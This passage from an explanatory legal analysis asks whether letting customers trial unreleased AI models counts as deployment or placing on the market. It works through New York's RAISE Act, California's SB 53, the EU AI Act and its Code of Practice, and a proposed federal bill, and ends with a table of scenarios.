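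The match dates from 27 March 2026, when the governor signed the amended text, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The earlier text defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model and making it "foreseeably available" to third parties. The second phrase would have mattered for a case like Honeycomb, the model that appeared in Cursor's menu, because a developer that gives a model to a coding-tool company can foresee that the company's users might reach it. Under the current wording, Anthropic can answer that it made the model available only to Cursor and that the mistake was Cursor's.

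The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet applied to any of Anthropic's trials. The attorney general may then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and it must file a disclosure statement with the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. Because development alone triggers the filing duty, it applies whether or not early access counts as deployment.

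### The European Union

Under the AI Act, "making available on the market" means supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Placing on the market" means doing so for the first time. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples, which include access through an API, a cloud service and a copy on a customer's own infrastructure. The last example suggests that supplying one customer can be enough to meet the definition.

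In the example, Anthropic could therefore give the company the model for free and still be supplying it commercially, since it hopes to sell the company the finished version. Under the definition alone, the trial looks like a placing on the market.

The Act's exclusions for testing are of limited use to Anthropic. Kodama and Chen quote the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Another provision exempts research, testing and development before that point from the whole Act. Both exclusions end once the model is on the market, so neither can settle whether the trial put it there. The second also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which is a fair description of Stripe's migration of 50 million lines of code.

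Anthropic has a better argument from the Commission's general guidance on product law, which treats a pre-production unit handed over for testing as still in manufacture. A model snapshot that Anthropic may still change is a reasonable software equivalent. The analogy holds until the early-access company goes from testing the model and reporting back to using it to serve its own customers.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* does not mention trials or unfinished versions, but it treats a model used only for internal processes as placed on the market if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the EU. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models in real operational use would be covered. If they are right, and Anthropic uses a model that way in Europe, the model could be on the market before any customer tries it, and whether early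 access counts as placing it on the market would hardly matter.

Where a trial takes place also matters, since one confined to San Francisco does not put a model on the EU market. But Lovable, a Swedish company, tested both Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 before their launches, so the European rules are a practical concern for Anthropic.

Anthropic has signed the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signatories must complete a full systemic-risk assessment and any mitigations it calls for before placing a model on the market. They also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, and the code suggests "user access" as one. A first trial with customers would be a sensible trigger even if it does not count as placing the model on the market.

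Developers send their main safety document, the Model Report, to the Commission's AI Office before the model reaches the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that they must update it as the risks change. If the two-week trial counts as reaching the market, the report is due two weeks before launch, and evaluators would also need to start earlier. Kodama and Chen note that the code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release, and METR had ten with Opus 5.5.

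An early deadline would make Anthropic reveal less to the public in Europe than in California, because the Model Report goes to a regulator rather than onto a website. The regulator should already know about the model, since a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations in training. Anthropic would still have to publish a summary of the training data and give the coding-tool company documentation on the model's uses and limits.

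### Variations on the two-week trial

The table shows how the answer changes with the facts.

| What the company does | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model for free and reports faults | Not deployed | Unsettled; Anthropic has a fair case that this is testing |
| Runs the same tests but pays normal rates | Not deployed, though payment hints at another purpose | Same as the free trial |
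| Has already chosen the model and only prepares its product | Deployed on the first day | Probably on the market |
| Serves its own customers with the model, with Anthropic's consent | Deployed by the time they get it | On the market by then |
| Does any of these wholly outside the EU | No change | Not on the EU market until launch |

The customer that ran its monitoring agent on Opus 5 "in production" before launch comes closest to the fourth row. If the customer used the agent only to watch its own systems, it could still have been evaluating the model, but it was also relying on the model.

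In the example, the aim of preparing for launch day counts against Anthropic. Its pause in general releases may remove that aim, but a long trial is harder to describe as evaluation, because a company that has used a model every day for six months has presumably already reached a judgment about it.

### Guidance and enforcement

No regulator appears to have published guidance on whether a customer's trial of an unreleased model is deployment, and no enforcement case or complaint on the point appears to be public. SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and it says that each case needs its own assessment. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

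California has no obvious way to get a clearer definition of "deploy". Its Department of Technology must review several of the law's terms every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but "deploy" is not among them. New York's new oversight office has broad power to make rules and could address customer trials. Otherwise the question may stay open until an attorney general asks when a particular customer first got a particular model. New York's law gives private parties no right to sue over a violation.

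The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would define deployment differently. It would ban the deployment of advanced systems whose developers had not complied with a federal evaluation programme. Kwon and Casper report that it defines deploying as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". By their account, the purpose of the access does not matter. Under that definition, the coding-tool company's two weeks of access would probably count as deployment from the first day, even though the model itself would stay on Anthropic's servers.
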